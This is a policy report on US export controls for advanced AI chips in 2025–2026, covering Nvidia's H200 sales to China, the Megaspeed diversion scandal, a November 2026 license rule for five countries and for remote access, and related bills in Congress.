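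By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Running them all at their maximum of 700 watts each would take about 420 megawatts, excluding cooling. Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000 chips on the mainland.

Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with that stockpile. In the quarter that ended on October 25, the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At $23,500 each, Anthropic's price for an H100, that would buy about 100,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $14 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the unnamed sources may have overstated how many chips there were. The $2.4 billion figure is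 more reliable for completed sales.

The licensed sales to China were also a small part of Nvidia's business, making up about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue it reported for the quarter. The tariff on them would have raised $600 million if the declared import value had equaled the sale price.

When Nvidia shipped the first H200 chips to China in August, it still forecast no data center revenue from the country, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue from them* (Stan, 2026). On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume.

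China's import restrictions are the most likely explanation for Nvidia's decision to stop selling some AI chips to China, because the company had little reason to add to a stockpile its customers couldn't use. American politics may also have contributed. Huang had resigned the week before, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* describes heightened scrutiny of the company's China sales after reports linking him to a suspected Chinese spy. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognized that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

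The halt was Nvidia's decision, and Kress did not say that BIS had revoked any licenses. At the start of December 2026, China therefore had approved buyers, a large reported stockpile in Hong Kong and no new shipments from Nvidia.

Some supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Beijing restricted the imports to avoid that dependence, even though Chinese companies wanted more computing power. BIS can decide whether an American company may sell to China, but the sales can keep Chinese developers dependent only if China's government lets its companies buy the chips.

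### The Affiliates Rule as a bargaining term

The Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, gave Washington something else to offer. The rule adds listed firms' stakes together, so it would cover a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 20 percent by another. Restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed firm owns half of a subsidiary that owns half of another company, the rule would cover both, even though the listed firm's indirect stake in the second company is only a quarter.

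The rule added fairly little for advanced AI chips, because supplying them to a company with a Chinese parent already required a license anywhere in the world. It mattered much more for ordinary goods, since supplying a listed company with anything subject to the EAR generally requires a license. It also burdened exporters, who would have had to investigate the owners of customers that appeared on no list.

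BIS stayed the rule for one year from November 10, 2025, as part of the rare earths deal with China. In the Federal Register document, BIS removed the rule's provisions from the regulations and scheduled them to return on November 10, 2026, unless it extended the stay.

The stay was useful in negotiations because the restrictions would return when it expired unless officials acted. If BIS had repealed the rule, it would have had to issue a new one to punish China for breaking the deal, which would have looked like a fresh attack. The stay gave China a reason to keep its side of the bargain and gave both governments a date by which they needed to talk again. A non-enforcement policy like the one for the AI Diffusion Rule has no such deadline.

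On November 5, 2026, four days before the rule's suspension was due to end, BIS filed an extension that moved the end date to January 10, 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for choosing two months and does not mention China.

China was more open about the connection. On November 9 its commerce ministry extended two suspensions for two months, both to carry out what the governments had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks. The first suspends an April 2025 ban on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses to 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The second suspends a ban on 11 American entities trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension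 of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Both extensions began on November 10, so they run out at about the same time as the American stay. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also describes the American extension as part of the truce.

A short extension keeps pressure on both governments but burdens exporters. BIS estimated that the first year's stay would avoid only 245 license applications. That figure probably understates the stay's effect, because many exporters would drop a customer with a listed owner rather than apply for a license. Exporters now have to be ready to check their customers' owners by January 10, 2027. They learned of the last extension only four days before the previous deadline.

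## The five-country license requirement of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them from data centers in Southeast Asia. In the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, BIS restricted these rentals and required a license for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. So on the day BIS formally repealed the three tiers, it created a new middle group of countries that are not under an arms embargo but can no longer get chips as freely as Poland or India.

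### Who needs a license

None of the five countries had been under the 2023 chip controls. The new requirement covers transfers within each country as well as shipments to it, so a Malaysian reseller needs a license to pass servers on to a Malaysian data center. Whether a license is needed depends mainly on where the chips are going. A Singaporean company needs a license for a data center in Singapore but not for one in India, though a Chinese company needs a license wherever in the world its data center is.

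Chips need no license if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, although the exporter must file reports, according to Morrison Foerster. Amazon could therefore fill a data center near Kuala Lumpur with H100s without a license, while a Malaysian competitor would need one for even a single server. A Japanese or German company would also need a license, because the exemption does not extend to allies.

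Applicants may not get the presumption of approval that Saudi buyers have had since 2023. In its overview of the changes, BIS promised case-by-case review for the new licenses for remote access but gave no review policy for the five countries.

The listing also affects companies that design chips. When a designer is in a country with a license requirement, BIS gives foundries and chip packagers fewer ways to overcome the presumption that certain advanced chips fall under entry 3A090.a. A Singaporean start-up with its own AI chip may therefore find it harder to have the chip made in Taiwan, even if nobody suspects the company of smuggling.

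### The Megaspeed affair

BIS issued the rule during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power. In early November, reports emerged that Megaspeed had funneled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the same week, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had once led Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections. It has opened its own inquiry into its export practices (AFP, *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

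At $23,500 per H100, $7.5 billion would buy about 320,000 chips, more than six times the AI Diffusion Rule's basic allocation for a country. The actual number is probably lower, because newer chips cost more and the $7.5 billion may include whole servers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, but possibly only some of those chips went to China.

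The allegations involve two kinds of conduct. Sending the chips to China without a license was already illegal, but renting them to Chinese companies from a data center in Malaysia was legal, at least under BIS's position at the time. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that Megaspeed provided computing power to Chinese companies this way. The five-country requirement is aimed at the diversion of chips to China, while the control on remote access is aimed at rentals.

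US officials said they began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it in Singapore with local police in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), which also reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. BIS imposed the five-country requirement seventeen months after the inspection.

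The AI Diffusion Rule would not have helped much either. Its compliance date was mid-May 2025, a few weeks before Nvidia cut Megaspeed off, so most of Megaspeed's direct purchases must have come earlier. The rule could still have made it harder for Megaspeed to buy through resellers afterward.

### The evidence and the response in each country

BIS said it listed all five countries because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on to places not approved to receive them. Its overview of the rule contains no evidence on individual countries, so the evidence for listing each one comes from court cases, police inquiries and press reports.

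**Singapore** is where Megaspeed is based and where prosecutors brought the $390 million server case in 2025. It also accounts for a large share of Nvidia's billing, but *Nvidia's CEO probe and Singapore ties* (Chee, 2026) explains that most of the shipments billed there were for customers in other countries. The new requirement only partly prevents smugglers from benefiting from a respectable Singaporean address. If a Singaporean company buys servers and has them delivered to India, the destination is India and the sale needs no license.

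Two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the measure, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The government defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws. It was also talking to US officials and the affected companies.

**Malaysia** hosts data centers with chips that Megaspeed rented to Chinese companies. According to Baker Botts' *Post Recission Forecasting the Trajectory of the New U.S. AI Chip Policy*, Malaysia and Thailand had attracted attention in Washington since 2025 because of surging chip shipments and heavy investment in data centers. Large American companies are building in Malaysia, so a surge in shipments is weak evidence of diversion. On November 13, before BIS announced the rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking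 with customs officials whether anyone had re-exported chips and, if so, whether this was lawful. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* also reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. With eight chips in each, a common design for AI servers, they would have held about 7,300 chips.

Officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request and found unused server racks without the expected chips. Ang writes that this suggests the chips were never installed there. The findings don't show where the chips went. The Indonesian government said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect data centers.

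**Thailand** has less public evidence against it than its three neighbors. Officials had reportedly considered curbs on it in May 2025, but Baker Botts again gives shipments and investment as the grounds for the license requirement. Kirida Bhaopichitr, the vice minister for commerce, came closest to accepting the American reasoning. She told CNBC that Thailand was prepared for the rule, did not want to be a hub for moving chips to China, and would examine data centers more closely.

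Brazil is the hardest listing to explain. According to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), BIS never gave a reason for it in the rule, and the most likely explanation is a data center being built for TikTok at the port of Pecém. If so, BIS may be less concerned about smuggling than about who will use the computing power. A Brazilian-owned data center with a Chinese tenant would not have needed a license under the older headquarters-based requirement, as long as the tenant did not count as a recipient of the chips.

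Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, writes that the measure puts at risk both planned private data centers supported by Redata, a Brazilian incentive program, and the Brazilian federal government's planned purchase of a supercomputer. Queiroz also notes that the measure lets Washington approve or refuse each sale by its own security criteria, rather than imposing an embargo. President Lula's government said it was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

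The public evidence is therefore reasonably strong for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, though much of it comes from a single company that disputes it. The evidence for Thailand is thin, and the case for Brazil is a plausible guess. BIS may have intelligence it cannot publish, but it could at least have said which kind of risk it saw in each country.

### How countries join and leave the list

The Secretary of Commerce can extend the license requirement to any other country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, but does not need that official's agreement. This requires less consultation than ECRA's usual process, which involves three departments. Two congressional committees receive advance notice of changes to the EAR, but a designation may not require that notice if lawyers do not count it as a change to the regulations.

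To justify listing the five countries, BIS calls their risk of diversion "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and "unacceptable" in the explanation that follows. Many countries must have a higher-than-normal risk, whatever the general level of smuggling, while an unacceptable risk implies that a country has crossed a limit. BIS offers no measure for either, such as a number of missing chips or failed inspections, so a government in Manila or New Delhi cannot tell how close it is to a designation.

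BIS also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It said it would consider:

- import restrictions;
- new license requirements for advanced chips;
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system;
- for the foreign companies and individuals involved, places on the Entity List and temporary bans on receiving exports.

Import restrictions would need a different legal basis, because ECRA covers exports. A lower country-group status could hurt a country more than the chip license itself, because the group affects access to many goods besides chips. Singapore, for instance, is in Country Group A:6, one of the lists of closer partners. BIS can change a country's group quickly, as it did when it promoted the UAE from D:4 to A:5 in July 2026, and it could demote Singapore just as quickly.

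BIS does not explain in its overview what counts as tolerating evasion. A government that ignores forged customs papers clearly tolerates it. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a government whose laws allow local companies to rent computing power to Chinese customers. If it does, BIS is asking other countries to help enforce an American restriction on a business that is lawful in those countries.

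The overview sets out no test, review date or procedure for getting off the list. BIS can remove any of the five countries by amending section 742.6 of the EAR, where it listed them, and the Secretary can presumably withdraw a later designation. Governments and companies can submit comments until January 19, 2027, but BIS has no duty to change the rule in response. A strict Malaysian law against smuggling might protect Malaysia from further penalties without ending the license requirement. Negotiation is probably the most realistic way off the list, since the UAE improved its position through a partnership with Washington rather than by passing a published test.

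### Renting computing power to Chinese companies

The control on remote access applies worldwide. An exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if it has "knowledge" that the center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that are headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the control by declining to ask. BIS expects data centers, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

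The threshold is low, at about 760 H100s, which would cost around $18 million. It equals about 330 of Nvidia's B200s, at 36,000 TPP each. The low-volume exception in the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a Tier 2 buyer obtain more than twice as much in a single year.

A cluster of 760 H100s would take too long to train a leading model. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, it would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlled models. But BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models, and a few hundred chips can handle a good deal of that work. A low chip threshold also makes it harder for a Chinese developer to combine several moderate rentals into a large cluster.

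The rule addresses that tactic by treating "linked data centers" as one. Morrison Foerster describes them as facilities connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Malaysia, which total 7.9 million TPP and fall below the threshold. If the company also uses 400 in a linked Indonesian data center, the total is 14.2 million TPP and the operator's suppliers need a license.

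The same customer could stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. It could not easily train one model across the ten sites, because training requires constant, fast communication between chips, but it could run a copy of a finished model at each site to answer questions from the public. The control is therefore better at limiting training than everyday use.

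BIS's overview does not make entirely clear whether to add together the computing power that several customers use. It refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. If 20 unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 50 H100s in the same building, none is near the limit, but together they use 15.8 million TPP. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up computing power important topics for public comment. It also suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

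Two further provisions make the control harder to avoid:

- **Later changes of use.** A data center may receive chips for European customers and start renting them to a Chinese company a year later. The owner or operator then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export.
- **Foreign-made products.** The EAR often exempt foreign goods that contain only a small share of American parts. That allowance does not apply here, so building an American chip into a Malaysian server does not free it from the control.

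#### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same security threat. Without the exemption, Chinese shopping and video services would have had trouble operating abroad.

A recommender system and a chatbot can run on the same chips. ByteDance needs computing power for TikTok's recommendations and also develops AI models, so the operator of a data center that serves it would have to know which of the two a given cluster is running. BIS could require usage records or inspections as license conditions, but it could not impose those conditions on a wholly exempt operation, which needs no license.

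The exemption might have covered most of what a TikTok data center in Brazil does. Under the five-country requirement, the chips still need a BIS license, because the requirement applies to the destination regardless of what software the customer runs. That would be a reason to list Brazil even if nobody had smuggled chips through it.

#### Cloud access and the definition of an export

BIS's older view was that renting out computing power is not an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS took a similar view of software, under which a foreign customer could use a program on an American server without an export taking place, as long as the customer could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. Wiley concludes that the new rule considerably narrows BIS's position on cloud access but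 does not entirely overturn it.

The rule does this by controlling the chips rather than the rental. Shipping chips abroad has always been an export, and BIS now makes the license depend on how the chips will be used after they arrive. Putting chips to a new use within a foreign country counts as a transfer, so a data center can need a license without moving any hardware. BIS calls the control "a logical extension" of the headquarters-based requirement.

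The control covers exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to apply to a data center in Virginia that rents American chips to a Chinese company. The House has passed a bill that would give BIS more direct authority over remote access.

Data centers that already provided more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS promised to review applications case by case. An operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions", a less direct threat than a fine. BIS may have chosen this threat because the legal basis is weaker when the chips arrived lawfully and their use has not changed. Losing future supplies would still be a serious penalty for an operator that needs new chips every year or two.

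### How the administration made the rule

BIS had worked on a remote access rule for some time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing it as criticism of the department grew. The final document is 132 pages long. It took effect three days after its release, without prior comment, but shipments already in transit had a conditional 30-day grace period.

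The rule is interim but binding, and interim rules can last for years, as the 2022 chip controls show. Some companies still seem to have taken the word "interim" as a sign that little had changed yet. On November 17, the head of Asia-Pacific operations at Digital Realty, an American data center company, said the license requirement was "still an interim rule".

BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which surprised specialists. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This does not invalidate the rule, but it complicates matters for Malaysia or Brazil, because the BIS officials who will read their comments may not have chosen the five countries.

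A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), gives the most common explanation of the timing, which is that Commerce wanted to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Secretary Lutnick was certainly under pressure, but other parts of the government apparently drafted the response, which complicates that explanation. Reuters also notes that Trump left for Asia on the day BIS released the text and often threatens Beijing with technology restrictions before meeting Xi. Their meeting in Shenzhen was due on November 19, the day the rule took effect.

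In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, welcomed the rule as an important step. If the administration later offers to relax the rule in trade talks, as it did with the Affiliates Rule, it will have to explain that to members of Congress who praised the rule on security grounds.

### The 2025 and 2026 rules compared

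| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries where large buyers need permission | About 150 in Tier 2, plus Tier 3 | Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, Macau, and five named countries |
| National cap | About 50,000 H100s for each Tier 2 country through 2027 | None |
| Criteria for placing a country | Two for Tier 1, both vague | Risk of diversion, with no measure in BIS's overview |
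| Ways to get more chips | Government assurances, or approval of a company under published conditions | Individual licenses |
| American companies | Approval for large volumes, with at most 7 percent of their computing power in one Tier 2 country | No license in the five countries, if the exporter reports |
| Companies from close allies | Similar approval, with no minimum share at home | A license in the five countries |
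| Rentals to Chinese companies | Limits on training the most advanced models | A license above about 760 H100s |
| Time before compliance | Four months for most provisions | Three days, or 90 for existing rentals |

For most of the world, the 2026 rule is much looser. Buyers in India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland need no license and face no cap, although a designation could change that. Countries that wanted to become regional AI centers gain the most, as long as their largest customers are not Chinese.

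The comparison is less favorable for buyers in the five countries. In 2025, a Malaysian university could have bought one server with eight H100s under the low-volume exception, but BIS has since removed that exception, so the university now needs a license. The Malaysian company that wanted 60,000 chips no longer faces a national allocation, but it has also lost the published route to national validated end user status. BIS could now license all 60,000 chips or none, and the company has much less information to plan with.

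American providers gain the most, because in the five countries they now face only the reporting duties and the limits on serving Chinese customers. This resolves Microsoft's main complaint about the numerical limits, but BIS has also dropped the security standards that Microsoft wanted to keep. Allied companies are worse off by comparison. A Japanese cloud company could have used universal status under the 2025 rule to build across Southeast Asia, but now has to apply for a license for each of the five countries where it wants chips.

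The exemption has a security rationale, since US prosecutors can easily pursue American companies, which have a great deal to lose. But Japanese or German companies can make a similar case, and BIS could have exempted them on condition that they accept inspections. By exempting only American companies, BIS gave local governments reason to suspect that the rule also serves to win customers for those companies.

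The 2026 rule targets Chinese companies' use of chips abroad better than the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited the number of chips in Malaysia but done little about Chinese companies that rented them for ordinary work. The new control applies to the customer in any country, so it still covers a company like Megaspeed if it moves to one that is not on the list. The five-country requirement applies only in the listed countries, so a smuggler who leaves Malaysia for India can buy chips without a license until the Secretary designates India too.

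## Attempts in Congress to limit or fix chip access by statute

Congress did not vote on the AI Diffusion Rule, its suspension, the Gulf licenses or the five-country requirement. Since 2025, members of both parties have tried to write some decisions about chip access into law, mostly decisions about China's access. By December 4, 2026, none of the bills described here had become law, but congressional leaders had agreed to put three of them into the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

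### Priority for American buyers

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act made the most progress in 2025. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren sponsored it. The Act would have required chipmakers seeking an export license to certify that American customers had priority. *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (MacKenzie) describes the requirement as covering sales to countries of concern, which include China.

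The bill set no fixed quantity of chips, so its effect would have depended on how long American customers were waiting for them. It would have been nearly a ban while chips were scarce, but would have restricted very little once supply caught up. It would have stopped BIS from licensing a sale to China while American orders were unfilled, even if the President wanted to trade the chips for rare earths.

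The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act on October 9, 2025, as part of its version of the defense bill. The vote was 77 to 20, but Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) explains that the measure was in a package of amendments considered noncontroversial, so the vote is weak evidence of support for the measure itself. David Sacks had urged Republican senators to drop it. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the administration worried it would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American chips. The House bill had no such provision. By December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that negotiators would leave the measure out of the final bill, and they did.

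The think tank CSIS, in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, objected that the bill would revive key features of the AI Diffusion Rule and cover older chips. The first objection is weaker than the second because the 2025 rule limited where chips could go but did not give American customers the right to buy before foreign ones.

BIS adopted a similar requirement by regulation anyway. Under its January 2026 policy on the H200, exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. BIS may have borrowed this condition from the bill, but the agency can remove it in its next amendment.

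### A ban on the best chips and a review of the rest

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 19, 2025, eleven days after Trump announced the H200 sales. The bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress of proposed sales to adversaries if the chips are at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Congress would then have 30 days to object. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025), Mast compared this to how Congress oversees arms sales.

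The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026, after adding a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported anger among Trump's supporters, who saw the bill as an attack on his authority. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted an outright ban on H200 sales as well but settled for the review, which he expected to delay them.

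The committee's version would also write parts of the January H200 policy into law (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026). BIS could then tighten those conditions but could not drop them without an act of Congress.

Under the ban, the President could not allow a Blackwell chip to be sold to China without a new law, so Congress could block sales by doing nothing. The review would let a sale go ahead unless Congress acted to stop it, and the President could veto that action.

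### What the record on arms sales suggests

Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the President must formally notify Congress at least 30 days before completing a major arms sale to most countries, but can skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. Congress can pass a joint resolution of disapproval, and special procedures stop the Senate's leaders from ignoring one. If the President vetoes the resolution, the sale proceeds unless two-thirds of each house vote to override. Congress could once block a sale without the President's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that vetoes of this kind are unconstitutional.

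Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution of disapproval. It came closest in 1986, over missiles for Saudi Arabia. Ronald Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him, 66 to 34. Congress still changed the sale, because Reagan had dropped the portable Stinger missiles from the package to win votes.

In May 2019 the first Trump administration declared an emergency over Iran to push through arms sales worth about $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Congress passed three resolutions to block them. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate fell well short of overriding the vetoes.

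Congress has had more influence before the formal notice. By custom, the State Department shows a planned arms sale to the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees and waits for any objections. Senate leaders used this to hold up F-16 fighters for Turkey until January 2024, when Turkey approved Sweden's entry into NATO. But the custom has no legal force, and in February 2025 the State Department went ahead with a large sale to Israel despite Meeks's objection.

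The same design would probably stop few chip sales. The House passed another chip bill in 2026 with far more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but Republicans would find it harder to override their own President on a deal he had just made. Congress would also have less time to block a chip sale. It can pass an ordinary law against an arms sale at any point before delivery, which may take years, but an exporter can ship servers within weeks of getting a license.

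The review would still be useful because BIS does not publish individual licenses. Members would learn who was buying, how many chips and on what terms before the chips shipped. If BIS approved all of the roughly 100 extra applications a year it expected under its January 2026 policy, Congress would receive about two notices a week and have about eight under review at any time. Committee staff could manage that many, but there would be too many for floor votes, so a few committee leaders would have most of the influence, as they do with arms sales.

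### Tracking chips and controlling rentals

The Chip Security Act deals with chips after they leave the United States. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on May 15, 2025, two days after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act*.

An amendment text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would give Commerce a year to require a mechanism for checking the location of each covered chip before it is exported or transferred abroad. License holders would also have to notify the government of problems such as diversion. Commerce could no longer choose whether to require location checks, but it would keep considerable control over how they worked, because the text calls only for technology that is "feasible and appropriate".

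A location check could reveal that a server sold to a Malaysian company was in Shenzhen, but not that a Chinese company was renting the server while it stayed in Malaysia. The *Remote Access Security Act* covers such rentals by adding remote access to the activities that the government can control under ECRA. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location.

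This bill would give the executive more discretion. Commerce would have to keep committees informed about its rules on remote access but would not need their approval. The bill needs no waiver because it would not require Commerce to restrict anyone. It would also let BIS regulate the rental itself, even when the data center is in Virginia, a case the November 2026 rule does not appear to cover.

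The House took up the Remote Access Security Act on January 12 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which has not sent it to the floor.

The Senate has passed one chip bill of its own, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), whose official text is dated May 20. It would reward whistleblowers who report export violations (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). The bill would not change which countries can get chips, but it could help BIS detect diversion, since a reseller's employees may know about a false delivery address long before an inspector does.

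| Bill | Main mechanism | Progress by December 4, 2026 | Effect on executive discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Exporters certify that American buyers have priority | Passed the Senate in the 2025 defense bill; negotiators dropped it | Would bar some licenses while chips are scarce |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Temporary ban on Blackwell-class chips; 30-day review of other sales | House committee, 42–2; leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill | Would remove one choice and delay others |
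| Chip Security Act | Location or inventory checks | House committee, 42–0; leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill | Would require checks but leave much of the method to Commerce |
| Remote Access Security Act | Power to control rentals | Passed the House, 369–22; in a Senate committee | Would expand it |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Rewards for whistleblowers | Passed the Senate; needs the House | Little change |

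### The defense bill in December 2026

In July 2026, a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill included the OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, and the MATCH Act, which concerns the machines that make chips. The package shortened the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks. Senate Democrats were then refusing to begin debate on the bill because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

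House and Senate leaders later agreed to include the three chip bills in the final text. The last approval came on December 3 from Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that he had never signaled support for them before. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the agreed measures:

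- Nvidia and other companies could not sell Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- A provision backed by Senator Dave McCormick would address Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers.
- Commerce would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad.
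- Allies would have 150 days to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. Companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China.

Several of these terms return decisions to the executive. Inventory monitoring could mean little more than a regular count by the owner, depending on what Commerce accepts. Negotiators also replaced a flat ban on servicing equipment with a permission requirement, so officials could approve the work for one company and refuse it for another. Faisal mentions no presidential waiver of the Blackwell ban, but the leaders had not yet released the final text, and adding a waiver could change the ban's effect completely.

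Congressional leaders have dropped provisions like these at the last moment before, including the GAIN AI Act in 2025. In 2018 the Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defense bill that would have restored penalties on ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, after Trump had eased them as a favor to Xi. Negotiators removed the penalties but kept limits on the US government's own purchases from ZTE. The final law also contained the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

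The defense bill is still the best vehicle for these measures. To block the Blackwell ban, a President would also have to veto military pay and weapons programs. Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020 over other provisions, and Congress overrode him within days. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, objects to using the bill this way and argues that the chip provisions would harm the American chip industry. His objection has merit on procedure, because members vote once on the whole package and cannot easily amend a flawed definition of a Blackwell-class chip.

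### Hearings, documents, nominees and money

Committees can put pressure on BIS without passing a law. On December 3 the Senate Banking Committee authorized Scott to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he fails to testify on December 17. Nobody audibly opposed the motion (Lotz and Pantazi 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Senators want to ask Lutnick about reports that he delayed action on Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said publicly that his department and others agreed on listing the company but that Commerce "has the pen".

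At the hearings, Senator Andy Kim alleged that Nvidia's general counsel had testified to shaping Commerce's export rules before their release and to sharing drafts with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. If this is right, it weakens the main argument for exempting BIS from public comment, which is that surprise stops buyers from stockpiling. Some Chinese buyers would have had advance notice that the governments of Poland and Malaysia did not get.

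Public pressure may also have influenced Nvidia. Three days before Jensen Huang testified, the company announced that foreign customers who rent out its chips must adopt software that can track the chips for US audits. Faisal describes Banks asking Huang why he now supported legislation that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against. Nvidia's requirement came sooner than a statute, though it is easier to reverse.

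Letters alone have achieved less. In July 2025 Representative Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick to object to renewed H20 sales, but BIS licensed the sales the following month.

ECRA gives committees a stronger way to get documents. Section 4820 of Title 50 requires the executive to provide license information when the chairman or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction asks for it, so the minority can request the conditions on G42's license without winning a vote. The committee must keep confidential material secret unless its full membership decides that withholding it is against the national interest. A 2025 law also requires Commerce to report to Congress each year on license applications involving certain listed companies in countries under US arms embargoes, but the report does not cover the Gulf buyers.

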